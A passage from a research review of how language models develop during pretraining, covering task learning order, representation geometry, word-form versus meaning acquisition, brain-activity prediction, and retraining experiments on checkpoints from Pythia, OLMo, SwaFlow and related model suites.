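*What do Language Models Learn and When?* compares ten models from Pythia, OLMo 2, Olmo 3 and LLM360, a project with two 7B models trained on different mixes of text and code. Its 91 tasks range from copying a string to arithmetic and translation, and 38 of them combine simpler ones, such as translating a word and then putting it in capitals. The study takes about 20 checkpoints from each model's first trillion tokens and uses a behavioural measure, the point at which the model's own answers first reach 80% accuracy on a task.

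The rank correlation between two models' orders averaged 0.81 over the 45 pairs and was never below 0.64. Copying came early in every model, followed by simple changes to words, then translation and other tasks that need knowledge, and finally the harder combinations. When the study instead recorded the point at which a model reached 50% or 80% of its own best score, the average correlation fell to about 0.5, and the lowest was under 0.1.

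The two rules can disagree. Suppose a model starts to improve at copying and translation at the same checkpoint and reaches half its final score on both at the same time, but ends at 100% on copying and 70% on translation. Under the fixed 80% rule, copying appears early and translation never does. Under the relative rule, they appear at the same time. The fixed rule therefore mixes the order of learning with the difficulty of the tasks, and difficulty probably varies less between models than order does. But under the relative rule, a model that never learns a task can seem to learn it early, as the RoBERTa study showed. The shared order does show that easy tasks become usable first, but it is weaker evidence that models learn things in a fixed sequence.

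The individual pairs show the same pattern. OLMo 2 1B agrees better with Pythia-1.4B (0.92) than with OLMo 2 13B (0.72), and OLMo 2 7B agrees better with one of the LLM360 models (0.92) than with OLMo 2 1B (0.80). Models of similar size or ability seem to resemble each other more than models from the same family do. This may be partly because the study puts all the tasks a model never masters into a single group at the end, and models of similar ability fail on similar tasks.

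The study also measures how models represent tasks. It averages a model's activations over the prompts the model answered correctly to get one vector per task. It then uses the learning curves of tasks with similar vectors to predict how the model's accuracy on a combined task will develop. Across nine models, the predictions explained between 68% and 84% of the variation on average. When the predictions were based only on simple tasks, the average error rose by 13.5 percentage points, so the curves of combined tasks share something that those of simple tasks lack. For each model, the researchers used whichever method of extracting vectors worked best, which makes the results look somewhat better than they otherwise would.

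### The number of directions a model uses

A measure that needs no labels avoids the problem of task difficulty. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, looked at the last layer's activations for the final token of many passages and asked how evenly they spread over the available directions. If *p*<sub>i</sub> is the share of the variance along direction *i*, the effective rank is

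$$\exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\right)$$

The effective rank is 2 when two directions each have half the variance, and 1.38 when one has 90% and the other 10%.

In Pythia and OLMo 2, the effective rank dropped sharply at the start of training, then rose, and later fell again. Li and colleagues found the same three phases in other layers and in models below a billion parameters. During the rise, Pythia's predictions came to match the frequencies of short word sequences in its training text. Accuracy on factual questions improved mainly during the second fall. OLMo 2 7B went through further rises and falls late in its much longer training.

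Li and colleagues note that the initial drop coincides with warm-up. Warm-up ends after 3.0 billion tokens in Pythia and 8.4 billion in OLMo 2 7B, so if the drop ends with warm-up in both, a fixed amount of text can't be the cause. A fixed number of steps still could be. Warm-up ends at step 1,430 in Pythia and step 2,000 in OLMo 2 7B, and we can't tell these apart in Pythia because it has no checkpoint between steps 1,000 and 2,000.

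Li and colleagues also removed the ten activation directions with the most variance and measured accuracy on a multiple-choice science test. Accuracy fell from 97.0% to 96.6% for OLMo 2 7B and from 89.6% to 89.3% for Pythia-6.9B. When they kept only those ten directions, accuracy fell to 15.5% and 20.2%, respectively. In both models, the highest-variance directions carry little of the information needed for the test, which matters to anyone who compresses activations before probing.

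### Word forms and word meanings

*Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (Shirin Abkenar, Fu and colleagues, 2026) concludes that Pythia and Olmo 3 7B both learn the forms of words before their meanings. To test word forms, the researchers used about 30 prompts such as "I love" and checked whether the model gave "books" a higher probability than "book". To test meanings, they measured the cosine similarity between a word's embedding at each checkpoint and at the final one. The conclusion therefore rests on comparing a measure of behaviour with a measure of representations.

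| Measure | Pythia | Olmo 3 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Preference for the right form starts to grow | By about 100 million tokens | No checkpoints early enough |
| Preference levels off | 1 to 10 billion tokens | 10 to 100 billion tokens |
| Similarity to the final embedding levels off | After 100 billion tokens | About 2 trillion tokens |

The order is the same in both families, but the measures aren't comparable. Similarity to the final checkpoint shows when a vector stops changing, which may be long after it has become informative. In Pythia-160M, for example, probes by He and colleagues could already recognize all 35 of their categories of word meaning at step 1,000, about 2 billion tokens into training.

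The levelling-off points also look like a product of the training schedule. Pythia levels off at 100 billion of its 300 billion training tokens and Olmo 3 7B at 2 trillion of its 5.9 trillion, both about a third of the way through the run. If models needed a certain amount of text to learn meanings, the two families should level off at similar token counts. Instead, the counts differ twentyfold, in line with the lengths of the runs, which suggests that the embeddings settle as the learning rate falls. A better test would train probes for word meanings and word forms on the same checkpoints and compare them.

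### Predicting brain activity

Bonnasse-Gahot and Pallier (2026), in *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations*, give a clearer example of replication. They found a pattern in one model family and then repeated the test in another. They used brain scans of 49 people listening to *The Little Prince* in English. For each small region of the brain, they fitted a linear model to predict its activity from a language model's activations for the same text. This method is similar to probing, but it predicts brain signals instead of labels.

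The analysis covered ten checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B, from 1 billion to about 4 trillion tokens. Over training, the predictions became better for the left hemisphere than for the right. This gap opened at about the same time as the model began to assign higher probability to grammatical sentences than to ungrammatical ones and to generate well-formed text. The gap did not follow the model's progress in arithmetic, in matching brackets, or in tests of knowledge and reasoning.

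The association with grammar appeared again in Pythia-2.8B and Pythia-6.9B, and with OLMo 2 on French and Chinese recordings. The tokenizer, corpus and length of training all changed between the families, so probably none of them explains the association. The timing is only approximate because each checkpoint was trained on about 2.5 times as many tokens as the one before. Two abilities that appeared at different points between two consecutive checkpoints would seem to develop together.

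### Architectures matched batch for batch

All these comparisons involve transformers. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* also includes two other kinds of network, Mamba and RWKV. It doesn't include OLMo, and it measures only behaviour, using the probabilities that models assign to words in ordinary sentences.

The study compares these probabilities with three simple statistics: how common the word is, how often it follows the preceding four words, and how similar its meaning is to the rest of the sentence. Early in training, every model's predictions came to depend strongly on how common a word is. They then depended less on that and more on the preceding words, and later the pattern settled. At their best, the three statistics explained 86% to 98% of the variation in a model's predictions.

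To compare architectures, the researchers used the matched runs mentioned earlier, called the Parc models. These have 130 to 169 million parameters and trained for 4,000 steps, or about 2.1 billion tokens. From step 80 onward, the predictions of any two of these models had a correlation of at least 0.93, even with different seeds and architectures. The early agreement is weaker evidence of a shared course of development, because all the models had learned which words are common, and that accounts for most of the variation at that stage. The later shift towards longer word sequences in all three architectures is stronger evidence.

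The effect of size differed across families. In Pythia, larger models generally entered the phases earlier, but in a GPT-2 family with two sizes, the larger one entered them later. The GPT-2 and Parc models also tended to enter the phases after fewer steps than Pythia, even though their batches had only a quarter as many tokens, so the phases don't line up across families whether training is measured in steps or tokens.

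Pythia and the GPT-2 models differ in corpus, tokenizer, batch size and sequence length, and any of these could explain the reversal. A difference between two Parc architectures would be much easier to interpret, because the corpus, tokenizer and batches are the same for both.

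## Evidence from retraining with one thing changed

The studies described so far compare existing models, so researchers cannot control how those models differ. Retraining gives them that control. A researcher loads a checkpoint from partway through a run, changes one thing, such as some of the text, trains to a later step, and compares the result with the same run continued without the change. These experiments give good evidence that particular text causes particular behaviour. Retraining whole models on shorter schedules has also shown that a checkpoint from the middle of a long run can differ from a model whose training schedule ends at that step, which affects how to interpret most probing curves.

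Suppose the change starts after step *t* and the researcher probes both versions *k* steps later. The effect on the probe's score *s* is

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[s_{t+k} \mid \text{changed}] - \mathbb{E}[s_{t+k} \mid \text{unchanged}]$$

where each average is over repeated reruns. Both versions have the same size, tokenizer, starting weights and history up to step *t*. Their probes also have the same number of inputs.

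### What has to be saved

A checkpoint that contains only weights isn't enough to resume a run properly. Pythia's optimizer, Adam, also keeps two running averages for every weight:

$$m_t = 0.9\,m_{t-1} + 0.1\,g_t, \qquad v_t = 0.95\,v_{t-1} + 0.05\,g_t^2, \qquad \text{update} \approx -\eta\,\frac{m_t}{\sqrt{v_t}}$$

where *g*<sub>t</sub> is the gradient and η the learning rate. If the gradient is mostly noise that averages to zero, the ratio typically has a size of √(0.1/1.9) ≈ 0.23, so a weight moves by about a quarter of the learning rate per step. If training restarts with empty averages, Adam's usual correction for this makes the ratio exactly 1 or −1 at the first step. Every weight then moves more than four times as far as normal. The averages recover within a few dozen steps, but by then the restart itself has disturbed the model.

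The researcher also needs the position in the data and in the learning-rate schedule, and the state of the random-number generator if training uses random noise. EleutherAI publishes most of this separately from the ordinary Pythia downloads. *Pythia-1B GPT-NeoX Checkpoints*, for example, contains weights, optimizer states and the training configuration, and the published data order supplies the batches. For PolyPythias, *Pythia-31M-seed7 GPT-NeoX Checkpoints* contains the full training state for each released step. The *Deep Ignorance Model Suite*, built to test whether filtering the training text can keep dangerous knowledge out of a model, also includes optimizer states. OLMo 2 also has everything needed.

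### Why the control should be a rerun

Even a complete saved state rarely reproduces a run exactly. The blog post *Learning (to reproduce Pythia 2.8b) pretraining* reports that when the 70M model was resumed from step 0 on the correct data, its cosine similarity to the published weights fell from 0.9999 at step 128 to 0.990 at step 512 and 0.933 at step 1,000. In tests on the 2.8B model, the number of portions each batch was split into and processed in succession mattered far more than the GPU type, attention code or software versions.

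Comparing a changed run with the published checkpoint mixes the effect of the change with the effect of the researcher's hardware. A fairer control is to repeat the same stretch of training several times on the same machines without the change.

In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) choose test questions, find documents in a stretch of training that seem relevant to them, replace or edit those documents, and retrain. In one experiment on OLMo 2 7B, they chose science questions that the model first answered correctly at the end of a 150-step stretch and still answered correctly much later. The run they used to choose the questions therefore scored 100% on them. Retraining on exactly the same text gave only 80.6%, averaged over three runs. Replacing the documents that a keyword search ranked as most relevant gave 50.6%.

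Replacing the documents seems to lower the score by 49 points compared with the original run, but rerunning the training accounts for 19 of those points. The original run had probably answered some of the questions correctly by luck. The same problem would arise if a researcher selected words that a probe first labels correctly at some step and then retrained the model up to that step.

The repeated runs also show that the remaining gap of 30 points has a standard error of about 2, so it is clearly real. The smallest gap in the same set of experiments, for OLMo 2 1B on general exam questions with a different search method, was 3.8 points with a standard error of 1.7, which could be chance with three runs per condition.

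Another of their experiments tested how models learn simple facts, such as the capital of France. Removing documents that mentioned both terms in a fact, such as "France" and "Paris", lowered accuracy on those facts, but accuracy stayed 31 to 67 points above what always giving the most common answer would score. Removing every document that mentioned either term stopped the models from learning the facts at all, although this meant replacing 17% to 44% of the documents. Accuracy on other facts barely changed. Text that mentions both terms is therefore one cause of learning a fact, but not the only one. This is stronger evidence than the earlier link in Pythia between how common numbers are and arithmetic accuracy, because common numbers may simply have been easier.

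### The pronoun experiment

Biderman and colleagues used Pythia to test whether the pronouns in the training text cause gender bias. They resumed training the deduplicated 70M, 410M, 1.4B and 6.9B models from 21 billion tokens before the end (7% of the run, or about 10,000 steps). The models then saw the same text in the same order, except that feminine pronouns replaced the masculine ones. For the 1.4B model, they also tried changing the pronouns over the last 63 billion tokens (21% of the run).

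They measured bias with two behavioural tests. For WinoBias, they gave the model a sentence about two people with different occupations, such as a mover and a librarian, and asked whether "him" or "her" could replace one of them. The score is the share of stereotypical answers, and 0.5 means no bias. CrowS-Pairs contains pairs of sentences, one more stereotyped than the other, and the score is how often the model assigns a higher probability to the more stereotyped sentence.

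On WinoBias, stereotypical answers became less common at every model size, and the 6.9B model went from mostly stereotypical answers to mostly anti-stereotypical ones. CrowS-Pairs scores also fell at every size, most clearly in the larger models, which were more biased before the intervention. Accuracy on LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict a passage's last word, changed little, so the intervention had not simply damaged the models.

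These effects are notable because the interventions came so late in training. Under Pythia's schedule, the learning rate was at about 11% of its peak when the shorter intervention began and 20% when the longer one did. The deduplicated models were also on their second pass through the data, so they had already trained once on the same passages with the original pronouns.

Favoring "her" everywhere after training on 21 billion tokens without masculine pronouns could explain the WinoBias result more simply than a change in what the models associate with each occupation. If "him" and "her" are each the stereotypical answer half the time, a model that always answers "her" scores 0.5 and looks unbiased. A blanket preference can't explain a score below 0.5 on such a test, so the 6.9B result suggests that something else changed too. But Biderman and colleagues compared each altered model with the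 original run, without unaltered reruns, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

Nadkarni and colleagues later ran a version that avoids this problem. They changed pronouns only in documents that mentioned occupations for which the model showed bias. In separate runs, they made male pronouns female for some occupations and female pronouns male for others. They also asked the model which of two people a pronoun referred to, so it never had to choose between pronouns. Bias fell in both directions, after only 500 steps of retraining for OLMo 2 1B and 150 for OLMo 2 7B. Together, the two studies are good evidence that the pronouns used around an occupation affect a model's bias.

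### What a probe would add

Neither study shows whether retraining changed how the models represent occupations or only which words they choose. To find out, a researcher could train one probe on the altered model's activations at words such as "librarian" and another on the unaltered model's, each to predict whether the occupation is stereotypically male or female. If the probes did equally well but the models' answers differed, retraining would mainly have changed how the model uses the information. If the probe did worse on the altered model, retraining would have made the information itself harder to read from the activations.

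The probe could also be trained on the unaltered model and applied to the altered one without retraining the probe. This fails for models from different seeds, because their probe directions are nearly perpendicular, but it may work here because the two versions share the first 93% of their training. A probe for parts of speech would be a useful check, because its score should stay the same if the pronoun change had a specific effect.

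Much of this needs no new training, because EleutherAI has published the altered 1.4B and 410M models and a 70M model called *pythia intervention 70m deduped*. An unaltered rerun of the last 10,000 steps is still missing. At the speeds Biderman and colleagues report, each rerun would take about 36 GPU-hours for the 70M model and 500 for the 1.4B model.

Speck and Shepard (2026), in *Learned, Then Lost*, compared activations after a much smaller change, although they trained no probes. They trained a 124M-parameter GPT-2 model from scratch with eight seeds and four versions per seed. The four versions were bit-for-bit identical until step 200 of 9,536. At that step, three of them received a different sequence in one of the batch's 256 rows. The sequence contained a 194-token passage about a real person, a passage about an invented person, or random characters.

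Fifty steps later, the models that had seen one of the two readable passages predicted that passage about 0.04 nats better than the models that had seen the other, in all eight seeds. By the end of training, Speck and Shepard could no longer detect a difference. They also compared the finished models' activations layer by layer using centered kernel alignment, a similarity score unaffected by rotations, and detected no difference in any layer.

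The study compared activations only at the end of the run, after the effect had faded, so the null result doesn't rule out that the passage affected the representations earlier. A probing study should save checkpoints soon after the change as well as at the end of the run.

At the end of training, the distance between the weights of an altered model and its unaltered twin was still 44% of the distance between two models with different seeds. But when Speck and Shepard moved in a straight line from one twin's weights to the other's, the loss rose only 3% as much as it did between models with different seeds. The twins therefore computed nearly the same thing. Random characters had much the same effect as readable text. If a probe's directions move after a change in the text, researchers should check whether an irrelevant change of the same size would have moved them as far.

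### A checkpoint is not a short training run

A retraining experiment can also change only the learning-rate schedule. In *EvoLM*, Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025) trained models on 20 billion and 40 billion tokens, each with a complete schedule that finished lowering the learning rate by the end of training. They compared these models with checkpoints from a 160-billion-token run at the same token counts. They then fine-tuned all four models on 100,000 examples and tested them on the two easiest levels of MATH, a set of competition problems. The MATH columns give the percentage of problems solved in at least one of 16 attempts.

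| Model | Average accuracy before fine-tuning | MATH level 1 | MATH level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 billion tokens, full schedule | 46.43 | 17.85 | 15.10 |
| 20 billion tokens, partway through the long run | 46.07 | 11.44 | 12.64 |
| 40 billion tokens, full schedule | 49.38 | 17.96 | 14.88 |
| 40 billion tokens, partway through the long run | 49.06 | 9.38 | 8.72 |

The checkpoints did worse in every comparison. Before fine-tuning, the gap was only 0.3 to 0.4 points, which could easily be chance with one run per condition. The gap in MATH scores was much larger, at 2.5 to 8.6 points. Qi and colleagues attribute it mainly to stopping before the learning rate had come down, and warn against using such checkpoints as substitutes for fully trained smaller runs.

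A simplified example shows why a high learning rate can hide what a model has learned. Take a single weight θ with its best value at 0, a loss of *a*θ<sup>2</sup>/2, and gradient noise with variance σ<sup>2</sup>. Under plain gradient descent with a small learning rate η, the weight ends up jittering around its best value, with an average excess loss of

$$\frac{a}{2}\,\mathrm{Var}(\theta) \approx \frac{a}{2}\cdot\frac{\eta\sigma^2}{2a} = \frac{\eta\sigma^2}{4}$$

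Cutting the learning rate to a tenth cuts the excess loss to a tenth, even though the best value of θ hasn't changed. In a real network, the same jitter could make activations noisier and a probe less accurate.

A Pythia probing curve shows a probe's scores at different points in a training run planned for 300 billion tokens. A phrase such as "what the model knows after 21 billion tokens" suggests the score of a model whose training was planned to end there. After 21 billion tokens, Pythia's learning rate is still at 99% of its peak, whereas a model with a full 21-billion-token schedule of the same shape would have finished at 10% of its peak.

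Scores from the middle of a run may therefore understate what a model could represent after that much training, and a late improvement may come partly from the falling learning rate. This mainly affects claims about how much text a model needs to learn something, and comparisons between families with different run lengths. Comparisons between Pythia sizes at the same step are less affected, because every size is at the same point in its schedule.

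EvoLM didn't test probes, so it's unclear how large the effect on probing is. The small gap before fine-tuning suggests it may be modest for simple linguistic properties. To measure it, researchers could resume training from a saved state and lower the learning rate to a tenth of its peak over the next 1,000 steps. They could then compare a probe's score on this model with its score on the model that kept the original schedule and trained on the same text. This would take about 7 GPU-hours per checkpoint for Pythia-160M and 50 for the 1.4B model.

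### SwaFlow's constant learning rate

A suite can avoid the problem by never lowering the learning rate. Oba, Mizuki and colleagues (2026) did this in *SwaFlow* with models of 150M, 500M, 1B and 3B parameters, each trained on 2 trillion tokens. After a 2,000-step warm-up, the learning rate stays constant. A checkpoint at 500 billion tokens is therefore exactly what a 500-billion-token run with the same recipe would have produced, so *s*(*n*, *T*) equals *s*(*n*, *n*). All the runs use the same batch size and data order, and the released code can trace any checkpoint back to the documents it was trained on.

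The main models are an unusual type called flow language models. Training moves each token's vector towards random noise on the surface of a high-dimensional sphere, and the model learns to recover the original tokens. For comparison, Oba and colleagues also trained ordinary next-token models at the three smaller sizes. These have almost the same network and receive the same text in the same order, but differ where the training objective requires it, for example in using only earlier tokens as context. The suite has 386 full training states, including 150 from the next-token models.

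The 500M and 1B twins are especially well suited to studying the effect of size because they differ mainly in width. Both have 24 layers, attention heads of dimension 128 and a learning rate of 3 × 10<sup>−4</sup>.

Oba and colleagues' flow models made poor use of an uncorrupted prompt, and neither more parameters nor more training fixed this. They suspected the cause was that ordinary training corrupted every token in a sequence. To test this, they took each model's saved state at 1.9 trillion tokens and trained two versions of it on the same next 100 billion tokens. For one version, they left the beginning of about half the sequences uncorrupted. They then tested whether each model could pick the true continuation of a document from four options.

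| Flow model | Training unchanged | Some clean beginnings |
|---|---|---|
| 500M | 59% | 84% |
| 1B | 49% | 94% |
| 3B | 58% | 95% |

They call this test a "prefix probe", but it measures the model's predictions and doesn't use a trained classifier. The large gain at every size supports their explanation.

SwaFlow's biggest drawback for developmental probing is that its first released checkpoint comes at 40 billion tokens. In Pythia, probe scores for most linguistic tasks rise steeply between about 2 and 21 billion tokens, so SwaFlow's checkpoints probably come too late to capture most of that period. They are better suited to studying slower changes, such as learning about names.

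The constant learning rate also has a drawback, because it keeps the models' weights from settling. Averaging the weights of the final 3B flow model over its saved states lowered its held-out loss from 1.006 to 0.968, which suggests that the weights were still fluctuating. The learning rate also still varies by size, since the 150M models use 6 × 10<sup>−4</sup> and the rest use half that. The 3B flow model has no matching next-token model and, as in Pythia, a chance feature of the batches could affect every run.

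Two further limitations apply only to the flow models. The released states don't include the state of the random-number generator, so a resumed run draws different noise, and anyone studying a small change needs several reruns. These models also never trained on uncorrupted text before the clean-beginnings stage, so a low probe score on ordinary sentences might only reflect unfamiliar input.

### Changing the whole corpus

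Resuming a run shows the effect of changing the text from some point onwards. To see how the corpus affects development from the start, researchers need to train a new model on each corpus. *DataDecide* (2025) provides such models for 25 corpora at 14 sizes, from 4M to 1B parameters, with more than 30,000 checkpoints in total. The corpora include widely used collections, such as C4 and FineWeb, and versions with different filtering, duplicate removal or mixtures of sources. The paper uses the models to test how well results from small models predict which corpus will work best for a larger one.

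Researchers can train models of the same size on different corpora and test, for example, whether probes can detect named entities earlier in training with one corpus than with another. Comparing a corpus with a filtered version of itself is most informative, because two unrelated corpora differ in too many ways to tell which difference matters. Even then, the batches differ from the first training step, so the comparison loses the noise reduction that a shared data order provides.

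Runs with the same corpus and size but different seeds, such as the 1B models that Tang and colleagues used, are essential for judging the results. If these runs varied with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the best and worst of 25 corpora would typically differ by about 2 points even if the corpus had no effect. To avoid mistaking such chance differences for effects of the corpus, a researcher can choose the corpora that seem to speed up or delay a property at one size and check whether they do the same at other sizes.
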